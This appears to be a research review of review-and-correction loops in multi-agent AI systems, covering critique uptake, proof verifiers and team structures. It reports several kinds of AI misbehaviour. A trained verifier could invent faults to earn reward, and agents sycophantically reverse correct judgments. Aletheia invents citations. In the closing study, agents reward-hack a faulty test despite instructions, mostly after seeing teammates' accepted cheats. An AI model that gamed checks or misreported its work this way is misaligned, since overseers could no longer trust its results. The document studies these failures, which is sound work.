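Compared with a single model that can retry, both multi-agent systems used about 5.5 million tokens for each additional problem they solved. They solved almost no additional problems among the easiest ones, but on most of the harder levels the discussion raised the share of problems solved by 14 to 20 percentage points.

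In the pipeline, 86.1% of the reviewer's objections were to wrong answers, compared with 64.4% of the agents' objections in the discussion. But when an objection was justified, the next answer changed in only 33.6% of cases in the pipeline, compared with 93.5% in the discussion. Review corrected 5.1% of the flagged wrong answers in the pipeline and 28.6% in the discussion.

The rules of the two systems explain part of this difference. One agent's correction can directly replace the shared answer in the discussion, whereas the solver in the pipeline receives the criticism as separate advice and can write the same answer again. Yang and colleagues therefore treat uptake as a property of the whole system, not just the model.

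In one problem, the solver had to find the largest starting value that keeps a certain sequence from growing without limit, and it answered 1. The reviewer pointed out that some values above 1 also work and proposed √(1 + 2⁻²⁰¹⁹), but the pipeline still submitted 1. Yang and colleagues rightly present this as a correct warning that went unused, but the reviewer's proposed answer was also wrong. The correct answer is 1 + 2⁻²⁰²⁰, which is slightly larger, so copying the proposal would have replaced one wrong answer with another.

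Resisting criticism also had a benefit, as it did for Tanveer's solver. When the reviewer mistakenly objected to a correct answer, the final answer was still correct in 92.1% of cases in the pipeline and 70.8% in the discussion. These rates imply that, for every 100 objections, about 18 wrong answers were corrected and about 10 correct answers became wrong in the discussion, compared with about 4 and about 1 in the pipeline.

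It is less clear whether uptake explains the discussion's higher accuracy. Including every change made before a submission, review raised the share of correct answers by 5.8 percentage points in the pipeline and 6.7 in the discussion. These gains differ by less than one point, but the discussion led by 5.8 points on first submissions. Some of its lead probably came from better initial answers, since all three agents could suggest an answer before the group began to criticise it.

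A smaller test on 835 problems, with a different model (Gemma 3 27B) in the working roles, showed the same pattern. Uptake was again much higher in the discussion than in the pipeline (74.2% against 9.2%), but the pipeline solved more problems (65.6% against 58.7%). The discussion also did slightly worse than one model with retries, which solved 60.5%.

### Making the solver respond to criticism

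Yang and colleagues tried two changes to the pipeline. In one version, the solver had to begin its reply by acknowledging the reviewer's criticism. In the other, the system inserted the criticism into the solver's working text, next to the current answer.

| Pipeline version | Finally correct | Wrong answer left unchanged | Useful criticism that changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.2% | 48.8% | 33.6% |
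| Forced acknowledgement | 82.5% | 79.2% | 17.5–20.0% |
| Criticism in the working text | 86.3% | 69.8% | 22.7–24.7% |

(The main text and the appendix of the paper give different uptake figures for the two new versions, so the table shows both.)

Forced acknowledgement made every measure worse. The solver could satisfy the instruction by writing the required sentence and then repeating its answer. In the chemical store example, a sub-agent could acknowledge that the sprinklers failed their test, then rate the risk as low again. It is safer for a supervisor to ask for something that depends on the objection, such as a calculation of how far a fire could spread without sprinklers.

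Placing criticism in the working text raised accuracy by about one point over the original pipeline. Uptake of the criticism was higher than with forced acknowledgement, which Yang and colleagues see as partial support for the idea that more direct criticism has more influence. But uptake was still lower than in the original pipeline, so greater uptake cannot explain the accuracy gain. The researchers suggest the change helped the solver earlier, so some problems never reached the stage where the reviewer had to object. A version with more rounds of internal review also reached 86.3%, but used 557,000 tokens per problem, compared with 422,000.

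Models sometimes fail to correct their errors even when they receive very good criticism. In an earlier experiment, *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.1 mini received the correct answers, and full solutions where available, and explained each error to the model that had made it, with the final answer hidden from the solver. The solver could try up to ten times. Llama and Claude 3.7 models improved, mostly in the first two to four tries, then levelled off below the accuracy they could have reached by using all the feedback. In a sample of tests with Claude 3.7, with and without extended thinking, poor use of the feedback accounted for 63% to 100% of the remaining errors, and bad feedback explained most of the rest.

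Jiang and colleagues could not find the cause. Neither a solver's confidence in its first answer nor its likely familiarity with the subject predicted whether it would improve. On multiple-choice questions, the models often returned to the same one or two wrong options even after being told those options were wrong. Accuracy rose when the researchers drew 25 new answers each time and discarded any that had already failed, but it still fell short of the target. A supervisor can likewise reject a repeated rating automatically, but only if it is certain the rating was wrong.

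A solver can also respond to criticism by changing the wrong thing. *Seq@K* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-5.2 correctly refused a request but gave the wrong reason. According to the feedback, the refusal had to rest on the user's gender. GPT-5.2 reworded the refusal each time but kept its original reason, the user's netball team. A supervisor that checks only whether the text has changed would conclude that the solver had acted on the feedback.

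Models showed less resistance to feedback in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026). A large model fixed 95.6% of planted faults with feedback and 86.3% without it, while a small model fixed 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without it. On natural examples, the large model resolved 89% of problems with feedback and the small one 53%. Correcting a described fault in a piece of writing is probably easier than finding a new solution to an olympiad problem.

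Some agents give in too easily. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) tested five models on judging whether code met a list of requirements. After a user complained without giving evidence, the models reversed 12.2% of their correct judgments that a requirement was met. This fell to 0.02% (one case in 6,130) when the models recorded their judgment of each requirement before the complaint and then followed a rule for revising it. In tests with four of the models, neither the record nor the rule worked on its own. For the chemical store, the sub-agent could record the evidence for each hazard with its first rating, and the supervisor could then require the sub-agent to identify which evidence the objection changes.

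### From detection to uptake to repair

For an objection to fix a wrong answer, the reviewer has to detect the error, the solver has to change its answer, and the new answer has to be right. The share of wrong answers that review repairs is therefore

**recall × share of justified objections that change the answer × share of those changes that are correct**

The table applies this to four of the systems.

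| System | Wrong answers flagged | Flagged answers that changed | Changes that were correct | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review (Tanveer) | 85% | 78% | 28% | 19% |
| Review by gpt-oss-20b (Tanveer) | 56% | 89% | 50% | 25% |
| Pipeline with a reviewer (Yang and colleagues) | 75% | 34% | 15% | 4% |
| Open discussion (Yang and colleagues) | 87% | 94% | 31% | 25% |

The pipeline's 4% counts only repairs that followed an objection. By any route, it repaired 11% of its wrong answers before submission.

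Yang and colleagues' pipeline broke down mainly at uptake, where only a third of the useful objections changed the answer. The quality of the changes also mattered, since few of them were correct. If uptake had risen to the discussion's 94% and nothing else had changed, the pipeline would have repaired about 11% of the wrong answers in the table, still less than half the discussion's share.

Tanveer's self-review had high recall and fairly high uptake, but most of the new answers were wrong, and many of the objections were to correct answers. The table omits those mistaken objections because it covers only wrong answers. Nilayam and colleagues found that the process failed mainly at repair. Their experiments had no separate reviewer whose objections a solver could ignore, and they counted a change of answer as detection, so their data cannot distinguish errors the model failed to detect from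 errors it detected but did not correct.

Whether a developer should try to raise uptake depends on how often the objections are right. Review raises accuracy when

**precision × repair rate > (1 − precision) × damage rate**

This is the condition from the first section, stated in terms of the reviewer's objections. In the discussion, 28.6% of justified objections led to a repair and 29.2% of mistaken ones led to damage. Repairs would therefore outnumber damage if more than about 51% of the agents' objections were justified, and the actual share (their precision) was 64.4%.

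The city's supervisor made 40 justified objections and 95 mistaken ones, a precision of only 30%. At the discussion's rates, these objections would repair about 11 ratings and damage about 28. At the pipeline's rates, they would repair 2 and damage 7 or 8. Both loops would lower accuracy, and the discussion, which has the higher uptake, would lower it more. The city should therefore make the supervisor's objections more precise before it makes the sub-agents more willing to follow them.

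## Mathematical proofs: loops with a strict verifier

Reviewers can make more precise objections in mathematics than in most fields because a proof sets out the steps of its argument. The olympiad experiments in the previous section required only the right final answer, but the systems below require a complete proof and count a correct answer with faulty reasoning as wrong.

### Five clean readings

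Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a loop for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a school competition with six problems worth seven points each. One model plays every role:

1. The model writes a solution.
2. It reviews and improves its own work. This step gives it more room to think, because Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always used up its limit of 32,768 thinking tokens in step 1.
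3. With a different prompt, the model acts as a verifier. It checks the solution step by step and lists the faults without trying to repair them.
4. In an optional step, the model reviews this list and deletes mistaken objections.
5. The model revises the solution and returns to step 3.

The verifier sorts faults into critical errors and justification gaps. A critical error, such as concluding from A > B and C > D that A − C > B − D, breaks the argument. The verifier then skips every step that depends on the error but still checks independent parts of the proof. A justification gap is a step that may be true but lacks a sufficient argument, so the verifier assumes it is true and continues checking. These labels show the solver whether the proof needs a new approach or just a fuller explanation.

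The system accepts a proof only if it passes the verifier five times. A fault that the verifier spots in 80% of readings would survive five independent readings only 0.03% of the time, compared with 67% in AutoMARS, where one acceptance is enough. The rule also rejects more correct proofs. If the verifier wrongly faults a correct proof in 10% of readings, the proof passes all five only 59% of the time. Step 4 can remove some of these objections, and the solver can reword a passage that the verifier appears to have misread. Huang and Yang report that the verifier rarely misses critical errors and sometimes objects to trivial gaps, but they did not measure either rate.

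The loop solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems whether it used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5. MathArena, an independent evaluator, had tested the same models without the loop. Each model wrote 32 solutions per problem and picked its best. GPT-5's chosen solutions scored 38.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 31.6% and Grok-4's 21.4%. This comparison doesn't control for the amount of computation, and Huang and Yang ran their loop repeatedly to get correct solutions.

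An independent test by MathArena is more convincing. It ran the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a university competition held after the code's release. The loop scored 94.5%, which would have placed third among 434 human contestants. The model alone scored 57.7%, though with less computation.

### DeepSeekMath-V2: checking the verifier's objections

Huang and Yang used only prompts, but Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier model to grade proofs in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Mathematicians scored a set of proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier had to list the faults in each proof and predict its score, and its reward increased as its prediction got closer to the mathematicians' score.

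With this reward, the verifier can earn full marks on a proof that deserves 0 by giving it 0 and inventing the faults. A prover that receives such a report would try to fix faults that don't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so invented faults reduced it. The average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, though the meta-verifier itself scored them. The accuracy of the verifier's predicted scores stayed the same, so the change improved its reasons for rejecting proofs but was not shown to reduce rejections of correct ones.

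The second check targets false rejections more directly when the system labels new proofs for further training. The verifier examines each proof several times, and a reported fault counts only if most of the meta-verifier's judgments confirm it. If no fault is confirmed, the proof receives a score of 1. Uncertain cases are sent to an expert or left out of the data. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

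The researchers also trained the prover to assess its own proofs. Before this training, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Its new reward was

**0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of self-assessment × quality of self-assessment**

The table shows what this gives when any faults the prover reports are real.

| Proof | Prover's own verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
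| Correct | Correct | 1.00 |
| Correct | Fatally flawed | 0.76 |
| Fatally flawed | Fatally flawed | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | Correct | 0 |

A prover that cannot solve a problem does better to admit it than to present a flawed proof as correct, and better still to find and repair the flaws before it answers.

For the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs using the reported faults, stopping when one proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. Experts found it had solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a US undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. When it failed to solve a problem fully, it usually identified the real faults in its own proofs.

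### Errors that survive the verifier

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, extended the loop from competition problems to research mathematics. Their system, Aletheia, uses Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think as a generator, a verifier and a reviser. According to Google DeepMind (2026), an answer that needs only minor fixes goes to the reviser. The loop runs until the verifier approves an answer or the system reaches a limit, and Aletheia can report that it found no solution.

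The verifier reads the finished answer without the thinking that produced it. Feng and colleagues observed that this helps the model notice flaws it had missed, perhaps because a long train of thought makes a wrong answer look well supported. Song tested a similar separation, with review in a fresh session, and found at most a small benefit, though those tests used programs and tutorials rather than proofs.

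In December 2025, the researchers gave Aletheia 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. It returned 212 answers, of which mathematicians could clearly grade 200:

- 137 were fundamentally flawed.
- 50 were technically correct but answered a reading of the question that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one.
- 13 answered the intended question, though in nine of these cases the literature already contained a solution.

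If each of the 488 unanswered problems represents a wrong proof that the verifier rejected, it caught 488 of 625 wrong proofs, a recall of roughly 78%. Yet more than two thirds of the graded answers it accepted were wrong. Most attempts at open problems fail, so even a fairly good verifier accepts many wrong proofs. The city's supervisor, by contrast, makes many mistaken rejections.

With a stronger base model, Aletheia did better on FirstProof, a set of ten problems from mathematicians' unpublished research. Two runs answered the same six problems and left the other four unanswered. Most of the experts consulted judged all six correct when the better of the two answers to each problem was counted. Of the 12 answers, three failed: one had a critical flaw, one was inadequate and one misread the question.

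Citations are another weak point. Without internet access, the model invented papers. After training in web search, it mostly cited real papers but sometimes credited them with results they did not contain. A verifier that checks only whether a paper exists would miss these false attributions.

Adding more votes does not remove errors that the verifiers share. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe a system based on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra that they entered in IMO 2026. The system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments, from two trained versions of the model, gave it full marks. The official graders awarded 30 of 42 points, one above the gold-medal threshold, while the system's verifiers and a separate jury of models had both estimated about 32. The whole difference came from two problems on which both gave the proofs too much credit. Moshkov and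 colleagues call this a shared blind spot.

### Finding a fault and confirming it

Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Finding two factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Similarly, a reviewer has to search a whole proof to find a fault, but needs to examine only one claim to confirm a suspected fault.

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, built a verifier called OSVerify around this difference. A proposer splits the proof into smaller and smaller pieces and lists possible faults in each. A validator then takes one fault at a time and classifies it as unreal, minor or substantial. The system rejects the proof if the validator confirms a substantial fault.

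On one set of research-level proofs, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.90 at separating substantial faults from other objections, but only 0.68 at separating wrong proofs from correct ones, where 0.5 is chance. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also suggests that finding faults is harder than judging them. On olympiad problems, a model checking its own answers was nearly always right when it rejected one, but it flagged only 9% to 13% of the wrong answers.

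The table shows the share of wrong proofs that each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of correct ones. All methods used gpt-oss-120b, which the researchers chose because the problems are hard for it.

| Method | Undergraduate competition | Mixed hard problems | Research problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judgment of the whole proof | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Vote of 16 judgments | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
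| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

A zero means the method could stay within the 5% limit only by accepting every proof. Each test had only 35 to 50 correct proofs, so the limit allows one or two false rejections. The researchers set the rejection thresholds on the test proofs, so the results may be somewhat worse on new proofs.

The city could add a validator to its loop. Suppose the validator keeps 90% of the supervisor's 40 justified objections and removes 80% of its 95 mistaken ones. That leaves 36 justified and 19 mistaken objections, which raises precision from 30% to 65%. At the first section's repair and damage rates, the loop would repair about 22 ratings and damage about 4, for a net gain of 18 instead of 5.

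### How much comes from the loop and how much from the model

The best-controlled evidence for the loop comes from Feng and colleagues' comparison of Aletheia with Deep Think on the same base model. On 30 olympiad-style problems, Aletheia scored 93%, higher than Deep Think at every level of computation tested, including levels above Aletheia's own. With about twice the computation, Deep Think solved eight of the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had answered as intended. This second comparison is biased towards Aletheia because it leaves out any problems that only Deep Think could solve.

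*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes newer systems. Rethlas is a loop with one generator and one verifier, while Danus and Pharos coordinate several agents around a verifier.

| Problem | Model alone | With a loop |
|---|---|---|
| A question about algebraic groups | GPT-5.5 Pro: wrong proof | Rethlas with GPT-5.5: proof in 44 minutes |
| A conjecture about matroid polynomials | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra: unfinished | Rethlas with GPT-5.6 Sol: counterexample in 5 hours |
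| Tangent classes of matroids | GPT-5.5 Pro: no progress | Rethlas: no draft passed in three runs; Danus: solved in about 5 days |
| A new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture | GPT-6 Astra Pro with expert guidance: no solution | Pharos with GPT-6 Astra: proof in 20 hours |

Liu helped develop these systems and selected the cases, so the table shows what loops can add but not how often they do. The systems may also have succeeded partly because they ran for hours or days. One of the loop's rules encouraged a small mistake in the algebraic-groups proof. Rethlas requires agents to quote every cited theorem in full, but the theorem the proof needed was in a copyrighted book. The agent instead cited a survey, which left out the part of the theorem that the proof relied on.

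There is also strong evidence that better models need less help. Huang and Yang's loop failed on Problem 6 of IMO 2025 with all three models. By January 2026, a newer Deep Think had solved it with simple prompting and a very large amount of computation. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model that had attempted about 4,000 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), reports that the model received most problems in a single prompt. It may still have checked its work, since a reasoning model can do so before it answers.

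Loops remain useful for catching errors in such work. Using stronger models than in the tests above, OSVerify found real mistakes that OpenAI's internal models had missed in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints that Nie and colleagues gave it. The preprints' main conclusions held after correction. OSVerify also found an error in an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory, after the draft had passed 12 rounds of review by models including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

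Stronger models also change which parts of a loop are worth keeping. Pharos dropped the outside consultant model that Danus used, and its agents work for one to two hours on each result instead of about ten minutes. Liu expects better models to make detailed instructions unnecessary, but sees less reason to expect the same for separate roles and limits on what each agent reads.

### What a formal checker can decide

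A language model that checks a proof can overlook a fault. Lean, a program for writing and checking formal proofs, avoids this problem by requiring definitions, statements and proofs in a precise formal language. A small trusted program, the kernel, checks that every step follows. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Liu notes that Alpöge released it in Lean, at a reported length of about 17 million lines, with a short explanatory note. The kernel can check a proof that is too long for anyone to review by hand.

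The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose someone wants to prove that one quantity is never smaller than another, and writes this as "a − b is at least 0". If a and b are natural numbers, Lean defines differences such as 3 − 5 as 0, so the statement is trivially true for every pair, and the kernel would accept a proof of it.

In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, for the case with an outside force. The proof came with about 230,000 lines of Lean, but Liu reports a dispute over whether the formal statement faithfully captured the informal one. Lean also would not have solved Aletheia's problem with misread questions. If someone had formalised the trivial readings of the 50 Erdős problems, the kernel would have accepted correct proofs of them.

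A person or a language model therefore still has to review the statement and its definitions, which is usually far less work than reviewing the proof. Nie and colleagues note that translating research proofs into formal language still takes a lot of effort, which is one reason to keep improving verifiers that read ordinary mathematical prose.

### What a risk rating lacks

Proofs suit review because mathematicians largely agree on what makes a step valid, and one serious fault is enough to reject the argument as written. A reviewer can point to the faulty line and ask for more detail. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a method that expands each step into smaller ones while preserving the original reasoning. Reviewers can also trace how a fault affects other results. When Danus withdraws a result, it automatically withdraws everything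 that depends on it.

The chemical store's rating lacks most of these features. The accident-free years and the failed sprinklers are both relevant, but there is no accepted rule for how to weigh them. The inspection file may also be out of date, whereas a proof's premises are given in the problem. Training a verifier would be harder because experts can grade a proof by reading it but may disagree about a risk rating. Later outcomes might not settle the disagreement, since years without an accident would not prove that a "high" rating was wrong. A mathematician can leave a problem unsolved, but the city needs a decision about every site, so a person must handle each case the system leaves unresolved.

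Part of the rating can still be checked like a proof. If a calculation shows that a solvent fire could reach the playground, "low" is wrong by the city's definition, however long the site has gone without an accident. The supervisor can check the calculation and the definition, and the sub-agent can defend a "low" rating only by showing that one of them is mistaken. Choosing between "medium" and "high" would still require judgment unless the city defined those ratings as exactly.

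## Team structures: where errors spread and where a supervisor stops them

The loops described so far mostly judge one answer at a time. In a larger team, several sub-agents each supply part of an answer, and one wrong part can make the whole answer wrong. Whether the team catches the error depends on which agents review which parts before they are combined.

### One wrong part in five

Suppose the city wants a single report on an industrial district. Five sub-agents cover fire, chemicals, flooding, traffic and evacuation, and each has a 10% chance of making an error. If the errors are independent, all five parts are right 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time, so the report has a flaw 41% of the time. With a supervisor that catches and fixes 75% of the errors, each part is wrong only 2.5% of the time, and the chance of a flawed report falls to 12%. For n parts,

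**chance of a flawed result = 1 − (1 − error rate × share of errors left uncorrected)ⁿ**

The 75% is recall multiplied by the repair rate, and few of the reviewers in earlier sections came close to that figure. The table shows how the result changes with weaker supervisors.

| Supervisor | Errors left in each part | Chance of a flawed report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 41% |
| Fixes 75% of errors | 2.5% | 12% |
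| Fixes 48%, like the city's supervisor in the first section | 5.2% | 23% |
| Fixes 48% and ruins 2% of correct parts | 7.0% | 30% |
| Fixes 75% of half the errors and never notices the rest | 6.25% | 28% |

The formula assumes that the sub-agents' errors are independent and that the supervisor is equally likely to catch each one. If one misleading file causes all five sub-agents to err together, only 10% of reports have a flaw. But in those reports every part is wrong and the parts agree, so a supervisor that looks for conflicts between them finds none. Sub-agents that build on one another's results can produce the same false agreement.

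In the last row, the supervisor shares a blind spot with the sub-agents, as copies of one model often do. More than a quarter of the reports are then flawed, even though the supervisor fixes three quarters of the errors it can detect.

### Four kinds of team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- **Independent:** the sub-agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them.
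- **Centralised:** a coordinator divides the task, checks what the sub-agents report and combines it. The sub-agents do not talk to one another.
- **Decentralised:** there is no coordinator, and all the agents debate until they agree.
- **Hybrid:** a coordinator runs the team, but the sub-agents can also exchange messages.

The researchers ran these on six benchmarks with nine models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 configurations. All nine models are much weaker than the best models of December 2026. The table gives the average share of tasks completed. The first three figures for independent teams were calculated from the published percentage changes.

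| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | about 21% | 31.9% |
| Planning in a crafting game | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |

Centralised teams beat independent ones on five of the six benchmarks, by 6 to 11 percentage points. They clearly beat a single agent on only one, financial analysis, where the relative gain was 80.8%. On that benchmark, the coordinator could assign regulatory news to one sub-agent, company filings to another and the effects on operations to a third. But independent teams, which check nothing, achieved about 70% of that gain just by dividing the work, so the coordinator's checking can account for at most about 30% of it.

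In the crafting game, each step depends on the one before, and every kind of team did worse than a single agent. The success rate was 70% lower for independent teams and 50% lower for centralised teams. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to craft the wall.

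Kim and colleagues say they gave teams and single agents equal token budgets. But they report that a single agent completed about three times as many tasks per thousand tokens as a centralised team, with nearly the same average success rate. These statements cannot both be true. If the teams did use more tokens, their failure to beat a single agent is even more striking.

### When a team stops helping

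Teams help less when a single agent already does well, and this is the most robust pattern in the data. Kim and colleagues put the turning point at a single-agent success rate of about 45%. This threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. In the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), they call it a practical selection rule and not a universal principle. Office tasks are one exception, where decentralised teams scored 66.4% and a single agent scored 62.9%.

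The city's sub-agents rate 95% of sites correctly, so splitting one site's rating among several of them would probably not help. *OpenAI single-agent LLM architecture reduces computational overhead relative to multi-agent orchestration* (2026) supports this with a test of OpenAI models on a simulated Mars rover. Separate agents for telemetry, terrain, risk and mission planning identified hazards no better than one model that read everything, and the single model generally reported fewer false hazards.

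Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that predicts success from the task, the AI model and the team. It explains about 37% of the variation in unseen configurations (R² = 0.373). A simpler version that uses only the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches an R² of 0.360, so the measures of team structure add very little. The full version ranks structures better than it predicts scores, and it picked the best structure for 87% of unseen configurations.

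### What "17.2 times" measures

Kim and colleagues report error amplification factors of 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised ones, 5.1 for hybrid ones and 4.4 for teams with a central coordinator, compared with 1 for a single agent. These factors estimate, from the tokens in each run's records, how much extra work arises when coordination between agents fails, rather than how many answers are wrong.

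Independent teams failed tasks about 1.2 times as often as a single agent, and centralised teams failed about as often as a single agent. A 17-fold rise in failed tasks would be impossible, because a single agent already failed more than half the tasks.

The larger figures are also hard to interpret. Agents in independent teams never communicate, and the researchers found no coordination failures among them, yet these teams have the highest score for work caused by such failures. Once the statistical model accounts for other differences between teams, the score alone does not predict success. The success rates do support the idea that teams contain errors better with a coordinator than without one, but the ratio of 17.2 to 4.4 is not a reliable way to estimate how many errors a coordinator stops.

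The rate of factual errors is a more useful measure. In teams whose agents check one another's work, it was on average 22.7% lower than for a single agent, and 31.4% lower in financial analysis, where numbers are easy to check. In independent teams, it was 4.6% higher. If the city's supervisor removed 22.7% of the errors in the five-part report, the chance of a flaw would fall from 41% to 33%. A supervisor that fixed three quarters of the errors would lower it to 12%.

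### Contradictions under a coordinator

Kim and colleagues also sorted the errors by type. Their "logical contradiction" is what the first section calls a logical inconsistency.

| Type of error | Single agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical contradiction | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Accumulated calculation error | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
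| Omitted context | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |
| Failure of coordination | None | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% |

Contradictions reportedly fell by 36.4% under a coordinator, though the reduction could be anywhere from 26% to 51%, depending on which value in the single agent's range is the baseline. Omitted context fell further, perhaps because a coordinator that reads every report can detect what one of them leaves out. Hybrid teams had coordination failures in 12.4% of cases, so the extra channels between sub-agents also introduced errors.

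In a separate comparison, contradictory material made up 2.3% of the text in a typical successful run and 8.1% in a typical failed one. The measure is doubtful because it counts statements as contradictory when a program rates their meanings as very different. The program may rate "the sprinklers work" and "the sprinklers do not work" as similar because they share nearly all their words, and it may rate two unrelated true facts as different enough to count as a contradiction.

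The coordinator does not have to be the strongest model in the team. On web research, teams with strong sub-agents and a weak coordinator beat teams with the opposite arrangement in all three model families tested. TAO had a similar result with its strongest model in the lowest tier.

### Missing and mistaken checks

A coordinator stops errors only if it checks the work properly. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) catalogued 14 kinds of failure in 1,642 recorded runs of seven multi-agent systems, using models from 2025 or earlier. Missing or incomplete checks made up 8.2% of all failures, checks that reached the wrong verdict 9.1%, and runs that stopped too early 6.2%. Together, these three kinds accounted for 23.5% of failures.

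The share of runs affected is much higher, because one run can contain several failures. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) re-counted the published data and found at least one failure from this group in 55.2% of runs.

Wrong checks also occur in runs that succeed. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the same catalogue to a different system. With Gemini 3 Flash, wrong checks occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 94% and 50%. Part of the gap between failed and successful runs is unavoidable, because approving a wrong final answer is itself a wrong check.

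A team's structure influences which check is missing. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes teams that forecast events. In one case, a chain of agents settled on a confident probability because no later agent asked whether the earlier evidence was substantive. In another, agents that criticised one another's forecasts suppressed a correct minority view.

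Sometimes the missing step is simple to add. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) reports that Cemri and colleagues got a 15.6% improvement by adding a check against the task's overall objective.

However, an extra tier of review can lose information, and he estimates that each tier loses about 45% of the findings from below. The estimate comes mainly from a research agent that mentioned a lone search result in its next message only 57% of the time. A sub-agent's report is not a search result, and the agent may have ignored some results because they were useless, so the loss in a review loop could be much smaller. But if a summary omits the failed sprinklers, the supervisor has nothing to object to. He also points out that sub-agents help contain errors, because mistakes in a sub-agent's working notes disappear when it finishes, whereas a lone agent carries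 its mistakes to the end of the task.

### Supervising only the risky exchanges

Reading every exchange between agents is expensive. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, describe SupervisorAgent, which steps in only when a simple program detects one of three signs:

- a tool or a piece of code reports an error;
- an agent keeps repeating an unproductive action, such as paging down through a document;
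- a tool returns a very long text.

The program uses no language model, so it costs almost nothing to run. When it detects a sign, SupervisorAgent reads the task and the agent's recent steps. Depending on the sign, it can let the agent continue, add a hint, replace the tool's output with a corrected or shorter version, or have another agent check a fact.

Lin and colleagues added SupervisorAgent to an existing team using GPT-4.1, a model without a reasoning mode, and tested it on GAIA, a benchmark of general research tasks. Average token use fell by 29.68%, from about 528,000 to 371,000 per task, while the success rate stayed at 50.91%. Judging by the percentages, the team solved two more of the hardest tasks and two fewer of the medium ones. On a programming benchmark with Qwen3-32B, token use fell by 23.74% and accuracy rose.

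Some of the saving is probably due to the baseline system using more tokens than it needed. AWorld, another system in the same comparison, solved 60% of the GAIA tasks with about 128,000 tokens per task.

SupervisorAgent would probably miss the chemical store's inconsistent rating. A sub-agent that lists the failed sprinklers and still concludes "low" produces no error message, repeats nothing and writes only a short report. A long inspection file would trigger SupervisorAgent, which would then shorten the file and could remove the line about the sprinklers. The city could add a fourth sign, such as a "low" rating in a report that mentions failed safety equipment.

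### When other agents can read a rejected answer

A supervisor can reject a bad answer without stopping it from spreading. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running GPT-5.6 Luna at medium reasoning effort. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. Agents had instructions not to bypass the tests and to report a task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer the faulty test expected. In most experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, often with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. The table combines results from several experiments.

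| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

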